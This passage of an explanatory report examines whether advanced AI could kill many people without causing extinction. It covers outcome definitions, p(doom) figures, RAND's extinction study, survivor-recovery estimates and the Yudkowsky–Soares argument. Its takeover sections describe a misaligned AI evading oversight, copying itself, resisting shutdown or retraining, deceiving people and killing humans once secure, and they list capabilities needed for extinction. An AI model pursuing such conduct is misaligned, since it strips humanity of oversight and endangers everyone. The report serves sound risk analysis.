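# Could Advanced AI Be Catastrophic Without Causing Human Extinction?

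## What "catastrophe", "extinction" and "indifference" mean here

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI could end human life or permanently ruin humanity's future. People who take it seriously disagree about what the worst case would look like. Some expect a disaster that kills a great many people but leaves the species alive. Some expect humans to live on, perhaps in comfort, under machines they can no longer overrule. Others expect an AI indifferent to people to leave nobody alive. These views differ on how much a powerful AI would have to give up to spare humans, whether it would value human life even slightly, whether anything could kill everyone, and whether humans without power could survive for long.

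People use "catastrophe", "doom" and "the end of humanity" to mean mass death, the fall of civilisation, the loss of human control or literal extinction, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. For example, an AI that could shut down every bank and power station on Earth would still need another way to kill subsistence farmers in the highlands of New Guinea.

### Four outcomes

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sorts the possible results of an AI-driven process into recoverable disruption or catastrophe, irreversible collapse of civilisation, permanent human disempowerment, and extinction. These differ in whether humans are alive, whether they have enough of a civilisation to build on, and whether they can still steer it.

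| Outcome | Who is alive | State of civilisation | Human influence over the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable disaster | Survivors, possibly far fewer than before | Survivors keep enough of it or can rebuild | People keep it or can regain it |
| Irreversible collapse | Possibly many people | Survivors can never rebuild enough of it | Varies |
| Permanent disempowerment | Possibly everyone | May run smoothly | Gone, with no realistic way back |
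| Extinction | Nobody | No human civilisation | None |

Extinction, the narrowest of the three terms, means that no living humans remain. A disaster that killed billions but spared a few thousand would not be extinction. Neither would a disaster that left a group too small or too sick to have children, as long as any of them were alive. Whether extinction then followed would depend on biology and on what technology the group still had.

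A partial catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors. The term describes only the death toll, so a partial catastrophe may end in recovery, permanent collapse or rule by AI. Forecasters set different minimum death tolls, so a probability for such a disaster means little without a stated threshold.

Sienicki and Sienicki define collapse as a large and persistent fall in the organisational, technological, economic and institutional capacity that a global civilisation needs. Length alone does not make a collapse irreversible. Survivors might go without industry for centuries and still recover, and recovery need not bring back today's states or machines. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020), a philosopher's survey of threats to humanity's future, sets aside "new dark ages" because humanity could recover from them, though they would be terrible. The entry *Existential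 catastrophe* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where much of this debate takes place, adds that the collapse must be worldwide.

Disempowerment means that humans are alive but have permanently lost meaningful influence over their future. It need not begin with a disaster. Governments and firms might hand one decision after another to automated systems because the systems do the work better, and each step might be sensible by itself. Even extensive delegation is not disempowerment while people can still replace the systems, change their goals or challenge their decisions. It becomes disempowerment when people permanently lose those powers, even if parliaments and ministers continue to perform their formal duties.

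The outcomes can overlap and occur in any order. After a collapse, for example, a society might rebuild its factories and farms but permanently lose control of them to AI systems. A disaster therefore counts as recoverable only if survivors can go on living, rebuild civilisation, and keep or regain their influence.

### Deaths and lost potential

"Existential catastrophe" covers all the permanent outcomes. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" too early or to ruin for good most of its chances of a desirable future. Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He divides such catastrophes by whether humanity gets locked into a world without humans, a world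 without civilisation, or a world whose civilisation is intact but terrible.

Both definitions measure the future that humanity loses. Neither counts bodies, and two imaginary cases show how far apart the measures can lie.

In one, somebody uses AI to design a plague that kills half of humanity. More than four billion people die, making it by far the deadliest event in history. About as many people survive as were alive in the mid-1970s. They still have libraries, seed stocks, power stations and the people who know how to run them, and they rebuild within a few generations. Their long-term future is no worse than it was before, so this is a partial, recoverable catastrophe and not an existential one. The nearest precedent is the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people, according to a figure from Ord's book that appears in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice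 and humanity's potential futures*. Europe recovered, but it didn't depend on power grids or global supply chains, so the precedent gives only limited reassurance that a modern society would recover too.

In the other case nobody dies. AI systems come to run the armies, courts, companies and research laboratories well enough that people are healthy and well fed. People hold elections, but the results change nothing important, and no later generation regains control. Sienicki and Sienicki would still class this as an existential outcome if the loss of control drastically reduces humanity's potential. The philosopher Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar verdict, except where the AIs would create a good future themselves.

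*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023), a survey of possible definitions, gives several reasons not to define existential catastrophe as extinction. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so what matters is whether it dies out early. The definition would also leave out futures that seem about as bad as extinction, such as a war or pandemic after which survivors live at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, or a totalitarian regime that uses new technology to control the whole world permanently.

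Greaves also notes that the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if humans gave way to successors with minds as rich as their own. Bostrom's wording allows for this too, since an AI built on Earth could itself be Earth-originating intelligent life. Ord does not mean to exclude successors either. *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, a forum post on the definitions, quotes Ord's explanation that the word "humanity" in them does not imply that only humans count. Sienicki and Sienicki treat human extinction as existential because they assume that no successor would carry humanity's prospects forward. Most people who fear extinction by AI would count the death of everyone now living as an immense disaster under any of these definitions. The distinction matters mainly for reading the literature, where neither "extinction" nor "existential catastrophe"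 necessarily implies the other.

Calling a collapse or a loss of control "existential" is partly a forecast that it will be permanent. Extinction requires no forecast about whether survivors will recover, because no one survives. Greaves imagines an observer just after an AI-assisted dictatorship has seized the world. The observer may think the regime will last for ever but cannot know it, and if it falls after ten years, then on one natural definition no existential catastrophe took place. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about collapse, since a failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible.

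### Misaligned AI, takeover and superintelligence

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The cause may be its instructions, what it learned from its training, or how it behaves once conditions change. In cases of misuse, by contrast, the AI does what its user asks, but the user wants something terrible, as with the plague in the example above.

AI takeover means that one or more misaligned AIs seize effectively all power from humans. The term doesn't specify how many people survive. Disempowerment is broader, since humans can also lose their influence through slow delegation, without any seizure.

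Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every task. Many arguments about extinction assume it, because such a system could presumably outplan any human defence. Arguments about loss of control can assume less capable AI. Carlsmith's argument, for example, requires only systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion, and that can plan and understand what power would let them do.

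Industrial expansion here means the rapid growth of AI-run industry, which could make Earth unlivable, for instance by covering farmland or heating the planet, even if nothing is trying to kill people.

### Hostility, indifference and slight care

Researchers mostly do not assume that a dangerous AI would hate people, though it often does in films. Sienicki and Sienicki call "Will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question. A system that chooses actions by how well they serve a goal may favour gaining resources, staying in operation and avoiding interference, because these help with many goals. Pursuing them can harm people. Carlsmith likewise does not think hatred is necessary, because harming humans may be useful to an AI if they threaten its plans or compete with it for resources.

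This report distinguishes three attitudes an AI could have toward human survival. A hostile AI counts human survival as bad and would give up something else it values to prevent it. An indifferent AI gives human survival no weight. An AI with slight care gives it a very small positive weight. Words like "care" describe how a system ranks outcomes, not whether it has feelings or consciousness.

A road crew is a rough analogy. Workers who are indifferent to hedgehogs will pave over a nest on the route and leave alone a nest a mile away. Workers who care slightly will carry the hedgehogs to the verge if it takes five minutes, but they will not reroute the motorway for them.

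A little algebra makes the difference exact. Let *b* stand for what an AI gains by keeping people alive, such as their labour or what it can learn from them. Let *c* stand for what it gives up by doing so: land, energy, the chance that people interfere. Let *w* stand for the weight its goals put on human survival for its own sake. An AI that is able to kill everyone, and that weighs its options consistently, spares people when

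*b* + *w* > *c*.

Hostility makes *w* negative, indifference makes it zero, and slight care makes it positive and tiny. An indifferent AI might therefore keep people alive while they are useful, and kill them once the trouble of keeping them alive outweighs their usefulness. Slight care changes the result only if the AI's net loss from sparing people, *c* − *b*, is smaller than *w*. Settling the dispute therefore requires knowing both whether an AI would care slightly about people and how much it would lose by sparing them.

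The formula is an idealisation, and Sienicki and Sienicki stress that an incentive in a model of a perfectly consistent agent does not show that a trained system will act on it. An AI that spares people may also still treat them badly. The forum post *Levels of Doom* (2025) considers AIs that care just enough to preserve humanity in some form, at least for a while, and concludes that many of the usual arguments for extinction would still be reasons to expect disempowerment.

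### What a p(doom) figure leaves out

In September 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI could kill off humanity within a decade. People in the field often summarise their view of the risk as p(doom), their estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a guide for general readers published the same month, defined p(doom) as a best guess at the probability of "an existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario". It added that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

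Axios then listed estimates from well-known figures, including Elon Musk, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei's was for "a catastrophic outcome", which could mean anything from a recoverable disaster to extinction. Axios gave no separate definition for Musk's or Hinton's. Differences between such estimates may therefore reflect different definitions rather than different levels of alarm.

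The same beliefs can produce very different values of p(doom), as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance that AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and an 80% chance that humanity would then avoid all the permanent outcomes. The chance of a catastrophe with a permanent loss is 30% × 20%, or 6%. The forecaster also sees a 10% chance that humans permanently lose control through gradual delegation, without any catastrophe. The chance of an existential outcome is therefore 6% + 10%, or 16%. Suppose extinction accounts for 2 of those 16 percentage points. The forecaster could truthfully report a p(doom) of 30%, 16% or 2%, depending on whether "doom" means a catastrophe, an existential outcome or extinction.

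The sum follows an identity that Sienicki and Sienicki set out:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*) + P(existential outcome without catastrophe),

where *Q* is the chance of avoiding every permanent outcome once a catastrophe has happened. People who think only of explosions and plagues tend to drop the last term, which is where a quiet loss of control belongs. Adding up separate estimates for collapse, disempowerment and extinction does not give the total either, because a future in which civilisation collapses and AIs rule the survivors would go in twice.

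Some writers define what their probability estimates cover. The essay *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a reply to a book that predicts extinction, defines p(doom) as the probability of misaligned AI "killing or disempowering everyone" and gives a separate figure for other ways AI could cause either result. This is clearer than most definitions, but it still combines extinction and an outcome in which people survive without power into one number.

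A time limit matters as much as a definition. *Levels of Doom* notes that the word "doom" doesn't specify when to judge the outcome. If an AI keeps people alive for fifty years and then stops, it has caused disempowerment by one date and extinction by a later one. Some estimates also give the chance of disaster if someone builds superintelligence, while others give the overall chance. The first figure is higher for anyone who thinks that superintelligence is the main danger and that it might never be built. Two people can therefore agree on the likelihood of every outcome in the table above and still quote very different figures for doom.

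## The case that AI could kill many people but probably not everyone

People who expect a partial catastrophe think AI could plausibly lead to a billion deaths but would probably fail to kill everyone. A disease, a war or a breakdown could kill a billion people if it reached the places where most people live. Killing everyone would also require reaching remote islands, polar research stations, submarines at sea and anyone who saw the disaster coming and shut themselves away.

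### Four routes to mass death

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, sorts catastrophic AI risks into malicious use, a race between AI developers or countries, organisational failures, and rogue AI. People could die in roughly matching ways, through deliberate misuse, military escalation, accidents in systems that depend on AI, or an AI's attempt to take power.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with more than 300 people, treats any such risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is an attacker's intent and means, vulnerability is the weak points in machines and institutions, and consequence is the resulting harm. AI can raise all three at once. But because the factors multiply, lowering any one lowers the risk, and a resilient society will lose fewer people even when it fails to stop an attack.

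Axios lists biological and chemical weapons among the main fears about deliberate misuse. Disease is the usual example, because it keeps spreading without further help from the attacker. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Karnofsky considers a world in which AI is obedient and companies sell it to anyone who pays. Customers might direct "scientist AIs" to invent weapons that nobody can defend against, until almost anyone could do enormous harm. The first victims of a released disease would die of the illness, and later ones would die of hunger or treatable conditions as nurses, drivers and engineers fell sick or stayed at home.

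Several things would limit the death toll. Attackers advised by an AI would still need skill, equipment and time to build and deliver a weapon, and each step gives the authorities a chance to catch them. Defenders can use AI too. People also keep away from one another once they know that a disease is killing their neighbours. Most attackers want land, money or obedience, which they could not get by killing everyone. The 1918 influenza killed somewhere between 1% and 5% of the world's people. An engineered disease might kill a far larger share and still leave many survivors.

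A few attackers might want to kill everyone. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) lists possible motives: punishing humanity for past genocides or environmental damage, clearing the way for AI, ending human suffering, or enjoying the greatest possible power over others. Such people have so far been rare and have lacked the means.

An AI accident could kill many people without anyone intending it if power grids, water treatment, payments and food distribution all relied on a few AI systems with a common fault. Most deaths would come slowly, from dirty water, spoiled medicines and food shortages. The Federation of American Scientists warns that AI makes already opaque systems more complex, so that errors go unnoticed, and that it may leave people less time to respond.

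An accident's toll is limited because people differ in how much they depend on these systems. With funding from the Forethought Foundation, Luisa Rodriguez studied whether a collapse of civilisation would soon lead to extinction. In one extreme scenario, half of humanity has died, and the industrial supply of food, water and power then stops everywhere permanently. Rodriguez expects billions to live for a while on stored food and natural sources of water, then to fight over what is left, and several tens of millions to survive indefinitely by hunting, gathering and subsistence farming. If 50 million survived, about 0.6% of the people now alive, a total and permanent failure of the world's infrastructure might kill more than 99% of humanity without coming near to extinction.

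Real failures would probably be milder. Most of the experts Rodriguez consulted thought it extremely unlikely that every critical system would fail everywhere, even if half of humanity died. Others were more pessimistic, because industries depend on goods from around the world that they cannot easily replace locally.

Military escalation combines intent with accident, since leaders mean to kill some people and end up killing far more. Critch and Tsimerman tell a story in which rival states hand their border defences to fleets of drones, programmed to attack when certain "red lines" are crossed. One drone's response crosses another's red line, and a small violation grows into a world war. Leaders who try to stop it look weak to their own citizens, and the drones keep fighting even as the people they defend die out.

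Nuclear weapons would cause most of the deaths in a war that began like this today, first through blast and radiation, and then through hunger if smoke from burning cities blocked enough sunlight to ruin harvests. Climate modellers disagree about how bad the hunger would be. The more pessimistic estimate that a war between Russia and the United States would kill more than five billion people, while others expect much less smoke. In either case, geography would limit the deaths, because states aim at their enemies and, according to Rodriguez, a nuclear winter that ended farming across the Northern Hemisphere might spare parts of the Southern.

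The last route is a takeover attempt by a misaligned AI that is too weak to succeed. Axios describes the fear that a rogue system would evade oversight, copy itself, resist shutdown and attack infrastructure. It might kill people to break their resistance. People might also cause deaths by switching off networks that billions of others need in order to stop the AI. An AI might act too early because it expected its developers to retrain or replace it before it had a better chance.

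Such an AI would depend on human labour. People run the power stations, repair the cables and make the chips, so an AI that killed too many of them would cause its own shutdown. Today's systems are not close to overcoming this dependence. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that they cannot yet cause humanity to lose control, although some AI agents have already acted maliciously on their own. They would need to become much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown.

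### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In all four routes, deaths slow down as the survivors become fewer, more scattered and more careful. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, researchers at RAND, an American institute best known for its work on nuclear strategy, tested whether an AI could overcome this slowdown. They published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025, and Vermeer described the work for general readers in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

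The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. A single good counterexample could refute it. They thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely spread to be wiped out. They distrusted existing forecasts, which often put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 between 0% and 10%, and wanted to know how it could physically happen. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

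They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, and reached a different verdict on each.

They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would send up less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all the usable farmland.

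The team found disease harder to dismiss. They judged a pandemic a plausible extinction threat but could not establish that it was a likely one. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study: "we cannot rule out the possibility". The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, so an AI would have to find them and kill them in some other way.

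The team concluded that ordinary global warming would not kill everyone even if it sped up, because people could move as far as the poles. But deliberately mass-producing much stronger greenhouse gases could leave people nowhere to go. The team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they could not tell what part AI would play in it.

These findings are more worrying than the study's reputation suggests. The study clearly ruled out only one of the three threats as a way to cause extinction. Vermeer concludes that causing human extinction would be very hard for an AI but not impossible.

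The pattern across the three verdicts is that distance and isolation protect people from bombs and germs, which have to reach them, but not from a change to the whole planet's climate. The argument that humans are too spread out to all be killed is therefore strong for weapons but weak for anything that makes the Earth itself unlivable.

From the three cases the team drew up four things an AI would need:

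- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not notice what it is doing;
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers, because the work of killing survivors would continue after society had collapsed.

In the team's view, an AI that lacked any one of these would fail, and none of their scenarios could happen by accident. Vermeer nevertheless thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. Because people value AI's benefits, the article argues against halting its development over this possibility. It recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the strongest warming gases, better monitoring for pandemics and more research on AI safety.

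Three of the four items on the list are skills, and a system far better than people at engineering, planning and persuasion would probably acquire them together. Assigning a modest probability to each item and multiplying, as if the four were independent, would therefore underestimate the chance of all four occurring. The objective is the only item that greater ability does not make more likely.

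The team also considered combinations of threats. If an AI used several methods, each could be less effective, since one could kill people whom another had missed. A much smaller population would also be more vulnerable to natural disasters, so it might die out later even if it was large enough to recover when the attack ended.

### How lethal a plague would have to be

The study's best-known figure concerns a disease that kills 99.99% of humanity. According to Scientific American, more than 800,000 people would survive, far more than the few thousand that Vermeer's team thought could eventually revive the species.

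Let *N* be the number of people alive, about 8.3 billion, and *L* the share of them who die. The number of survivors is

*N* × (1 − *L*).

With *L* at 99.99%, this gives 830,000. Now take "a few thousand" to mean 3,000. To push the survivors below that number, *L* must be greater than

1 − 3,000 ÷ 8,300,000,000, or about 99.99996%.

Fewer than one person in 2.8 million could survive. Raising *L*, the share of people killed, from 99.99% to 99.99996% means killing more than 99.6% of the remaining people, who would be the hardest to kill because they would include the immune, the isolated and the well prepared. For outright extinction, the expected number of survivors has to fall below one, which requires *L* to exceed 99.999999988%.

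*L* is also the share of people the disease reaches multiplied by the share of those it kills, so neither share can be lower than *L*. Even if the disease killed everyone who caught it, 83,000 people would live if one person in 100,000 stayed out of reach. This is why the RAND team regarded isolated communities as the main obstacle.

This case depends on how many people it takes to restart a population, and published estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Frédéric Marin, an astrophysicist who wrote a computer model of crews on space voyages lasting many generations, told Euronews (2018) that 98 people would carry enough genetic diversity to rebuild humanity after a disaster. The anthropologist Cameron Smith, who had earlier put the minimum crew at 14,000, objected that purely genetic estimates ignore real-world problems. An article in The Conversation uses a rule from conservation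 biology to estimate that a population needs 250 to 500 people to avoid harmful inbreeding, and 2,500 to 5,000 to keep enough genetic variety to adapt.

| Estimate | Minimum population | Humanity falls below it if fewer than this share survive |
|---|---|---|
| Marin, in Euronews | 98 | 1 in 85 million |
| Rodriguez | 100 to 1,000 | 1 in 8.3 million (for 1,000) |
| The Conversation, to stay adaptable | 2,500 to 5,000 | 1 in 1.7 million (for 5,000) |
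| Smith, in Euronews | 14,000 | 1 in 590,000 |

A population below any of these minimums suffers more inherited disease but may still grow. Rodriguez points out that today's ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Even Smith, the most cautious of the four, told Live Science that populations in the low hundreds can probably last for many centuries.

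Even if enough people survived, however, they might not be able to meet. If 3,000 survivors were scattered at random over the Earth's habitable land, each would have an area about the size of Denmark to themselves. Real survivors would cluster on islands and in remote valleys, which would help. Allowing for hunger, bad luck and distance, Rodriguez estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, well above the genetic minimum. On that estimate, a disaster would have to kill between 99.999% and 99.9999% of humanity to make extinction the likelier outcome. This threshold is lower than the one derived from RAND's "few thousand", but still far above the share of humanity killed by any disaster in recorded history.

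### Whether survivors would last and rebuild

Rodriguez calls extinction within a generation "exceedingly unlikely" after a disaster that kills half of humanity but doesn't damage infrastructure or change the climate. Rodriguez considers it "very unlikely" if 90% of people die, infrastructure is wrecked and the climate changes severely, and "fairly unlikely" if 99.99% die with similar damage.

One reason for optimism is that survivors could live for between one and ten years on the stores of a much larger population while they learned to farm or fish. Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming, so many survivors might already know how. As a counterpoint, Rodriguez cites fit, well-supplied European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. The more than one hundred members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they could not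 hunt as the Inuit did.

Rodriguez's most striking argument is statistical. Suppose survivors live in *k* separate groups, and each group has the same chance *q* of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is *q* multiplied by itself *k* times:

P(extinction) = *q*^*k*.

If eight million survivors lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that every group would die out would be only about 1 in 3,000. If the same people lived in 80 groups of 100,000, it would be 45%, and in eight groups of a million it would be 92%. But it is hard to believe that a group of a million people, with all their skills, would have a 99% chance of leaving no survivors.

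The formula's weak point, as Rodriguez acknowledges, is its assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. A drought in one valley does nothing to people on another continent, but a worldwide change in climate would hurt every group in the same years, and so would an enemy that was still looking for them. The formula therefore works for survivors of an event that is over, but is of very little use if something is still hunting them.

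Whether survivors could rebuild an industrial civilisation is more uncertain. Rodriguez examined this in a second piece, drafted in 2019 and 2020 and published more than two years later with a warning that parts were probably wrong. Farming began independently in several regions once the climate had settled after the last ice age, which suggests that people would invent it again. The industrial revolution happened only once. Some historians think Rome or Song-dynasty China came close to having one, while others think eighteenth-century Britain had a rare combination of coal, high wages and scientific culture.

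Survivors would have fewer easily reached resources than their ancestors had, but they would also have scrap metal, engines to take apart, and books. Rodriguez guesses that this would make the second industrialisation between 3 and 90 times faster than the first. On that basis, she expects recovery to take 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 on pessimistic assumptions.

Rodriguez turns these times into odds by estimating how likely humanity would be to go extinct from natural causes before recovering. The long survival of early humans suggests a natural extinction risk of about 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 0.4% over 3,700 years. Rodriguez puts the chance of recovery between 97% and 99.99%. That calculation assumes that survivors will eventually rebuild if they live long enough, so it leaves out the possibility that society stays poor forever. Rodriguez has since come to think this more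 likely, mainly because lasting global warming could make farming harder than it was for the first farmers.

Survivors would also have to hold a society together. Maher and Baum (2013), in *Adaptation to and recovery from global catastrophe*, expect institutions to break down and practical knowledge to be lost when the people who have it die. They suggest protected stores of knowledge, schools and libraries as remedies, and call their analysis preliminary.

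A collapse caused by AI could differ from all these cases. A failed takeover might leave factories and data centres standing, which would speed up recovery if humans got them back. If the AI was still running them, the survivors would have no industrial economy and would face an opponent that had one. None of Rodriguez's estimates covers that situation.

### An AI with no deadline

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on threats to humanity's survival, published a reply soon after RAND's study appeared. One of its two main objections was that a future AI would have no reason to confine itself to the three threats Vermeer's team studied, and that people cannot predict the methods of something much cleverer than themselves. This is a fair point about the study's limits, since failing to find a way to kill everyone does not prove that none exists, but it cannot show that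 there is one. A cleverer AI would still have to act through physical means and reach people scattered across the planet.

The more fundamental objection is that a conqueror rarely needs to kill a whole population to rule it. In May 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million people, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150. An AI could likewise take control by showing what it could do to those who resisted, or by deceiving or paying people. Once its rule was secure, it could kill everyone by any means and take as long as it needed. The Observatory concluded that the step to worry about is losing control, which requires far less than killing everyone at once.

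Most people in the occupied Netherlands lived through the war, so conquest does not always lead to extermination. Yet the occupiers deported and murdered about three quarters of the country's Jews, which they could do because they controlled the registers, the police and the railways. Foreign armies ended the occupation after five years, but after a worldwide takeover there would be no foreign armies to intervene.

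Suppose a ruling AI has only a 1% chance each year of finding the last free humans. They would have about a 37% chance of lasting a century and a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. The 1% figure is invented, but with any fixed yearly risk, their chance of survival approaches zero if the AI stays in power and keeps trying.

Critch, a computer scientist, and Tsimerman, a mathematician, wrote their classification to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone. They use "omnicide" for events that kill all or almost all humans, and sort these events into five categories by who, if anyone, intended to kill. The categories cover every case, and an event that fits more than one goes into the first one it fits. An intention to kill only some people counts if almost everyone dies as a result. The classification excludes extinction through falling birth rates. Critch and Tsimerman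 illustrate each category with a story but do not estimate how likely any category is.

| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story | Who dies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots outnumber and outvote people, and farmland gives way to solar panels and machinery | Most of those remaining |
| States | Automated defences escalate a dispute into world war | Almost everyone |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight governments, and one of them releases a disease | Most people |
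| Individuals | Groups rehearse an attack in simulated worlds and then carry it out | Most people or everyone |
| AI | AIs win a war, keep the survivors content, and later use them as raw material | Everyone left |

The last column matters for comparing this work with RAND's because Critch and Tsimerman's definition of omnicide allows for survivors, and three of their five stories leave some. In the terms used here, those three are partial catastrophes on an enormous scale. The story about individuals allows for everyone's death but does not explain how the attackers would reach people in hiding, which is the difficulty RAND's team identified. Only the last story continues to extinction. The AIs first win, then build an economy that does not need human workers, and then kill the survivors when nobody is in a position to notice or object.

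The story in which nobody intends to kill contradicts RAND more directly, because Vermeer's team thought extinction implausible unless someone was trying to cause it. In this story, the economy stops serving people. Robots come to hold most of the jobs and most of the votes, growing food becomes less profitable than other uses of the land, and pollution that is harmless to machines increases. People protest, but they are outnumbered and have nothing to bargain with. The story depends on several large assumptions, including legal rights for robots and the end of agriculture across the world, and it ends before everyone is dead. It does show that exterminating people requires intent only while they have enough power to prevent it from happening by accident.

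Both sides could accept most of each other's evidence because they describe different stages of a catastrophe. RAND's scenarios begin with human society intact and able to resist. Governments can notice and close a suspicious factory, communities can seal themselves off, doctors can work on treatments, and engineers can cut the power. The Observatory's argument starts after that resistance has ended, as does the final part of Critch and Tsimerman's last story.

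RAND's four requirements are easier to meet for an AI that has already won. It controls the physical systems, and it has little need to deceive anybody, because a plan to overheat the planet requires secrecy only if somebody could still stop it. It must still be able to run without human maintainers, but it could keep some people at work until its robots were ready. The last requirement is the objective of causing extinction, and even this may be unnecessary if the AI's other projects make the Earth unlivable.

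The argument that killing everyone is hard is persuasive when applied to a first strike. An AI that attacked a functioning world to cause extinction would probably kill a great many people, lose the workers it relied on, and leave survivors who could rebuild. The argument is weak when applied to an AI that had first made itself secure and self-sufficient. Humans under such an AI would be alive because it had a use for them, cared about them slightly, or had not yet reached the place where they lived.

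## The case that an indifferent AI would leave no one alive

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect that a superintelligence would leave nobody alive once it had secured control. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied the dangers of superintelligence for about two decades, and in 2025 they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

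### The premises

Yudkowsky and Soares have made the argument many times in slightly different words. Set out in order, it runs:

1. An AI can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal.
2. More matter, energy and control make almost any goal easier to achieve.
3. Human bodies, and the habitat that keeps them alive, contain matter and energy that an AI could use.
4. An AI that gives people no weight has no reason to leave those resources alone if taking them gains more than it costs.
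5. A superintelligence would be able to take them.

If all five hold, a superintelligence that gives people no weight kills everyone, deliberately or in passing. A forecast needs one more premise:

6. A superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would give people no weight.

Premises 2 to 4 amount to the claim that an AI gives up more by sparing people (*c* in the opening section's formula) than it gains (*b*), even if both amounts are tiny.

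Philosophers call premise 1 the orthogonality thesis. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online reference article, imagines aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People could work out how to make lots of paperclips without much trouble, so skill at reaching a goal does not depend on the goal being sensible. But the thesis is only about which minds could exist. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend this claim and then rely on a much stronger one, that intelligence and motivation have almost no connection in practice. Premise 1 cannot support the stronger claim, so the argument also needs premise 6.

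Premise 2 is the instrumental convergence thesis. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tested it on an idealised agent that always maximises expected value and whose goals nobody knows. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes. Tarsney proved that the idealised agent tends to choose more power when one option clearly offers more of it, but also that many options cannot be ranked by how much power they offer.

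For example, suppose ten outcomes are possible. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise any single outcome to a 25% chance, with the rest at about 8% each. An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster takes the first option, and an agent that only wants one particular outcome takes the second. Neither option is simply "more power". Near-absolute power, by contrast, lets an agent get almost any outcome it likes, so almost every agent of this kind would want it, unless seeking it meant giving up too much or the agent expected to do very well without it. Premise 2 is therefore most secure for an AI that could win, which is the kind that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

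Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the usefulness of power doesn't determine how far an agent will go to get it. Money is useful to nearly everyone, but most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also value fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but no threat to anyone. Thorstad concludes that the argument must show that AIs would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

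An AI that gives people no weight isn't restrained by concern for their welfare, but it could still have other inhibitions, such as a trained aversion to seizing power or breaking rules. Tarsney leaves that possibility open. Premise 4 rests on the unstated assumption that no such inhibition survives.

### Soares on sunlight, fuel and rivals

*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) answers people who thought a superintelligence might have no reason to go out of its way to kill anyone. The post offers several reasons why an AI would kill us, some much stronger than others.

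The argument begins with the energy in living things. Soares recalled, without checking, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to it in a day. An AI could use the extra energy to think faster or launch space probes sooner. Because the universe is expanding, probes that leave earlier can reach galaxies that later ones would miss.

The remembered figure agrees with one in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), which says that a square metre receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight per day, while the plants and animals on an average square metre of land store 100 million. By these figures, everything alive on land holds about as much energy as the sun gives off in 40 microseconds. An indifferent AI would still take that energy if collecting it took less energy than it yielded, but this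 is a weak reason to expect extinction compared with the loss of sunlight.

An AI seeking a great deal of energy could surround the sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) or take the sun apart. Earth would then freeze, and even people on islands, in submarines or in sealed communities would not survive for long.

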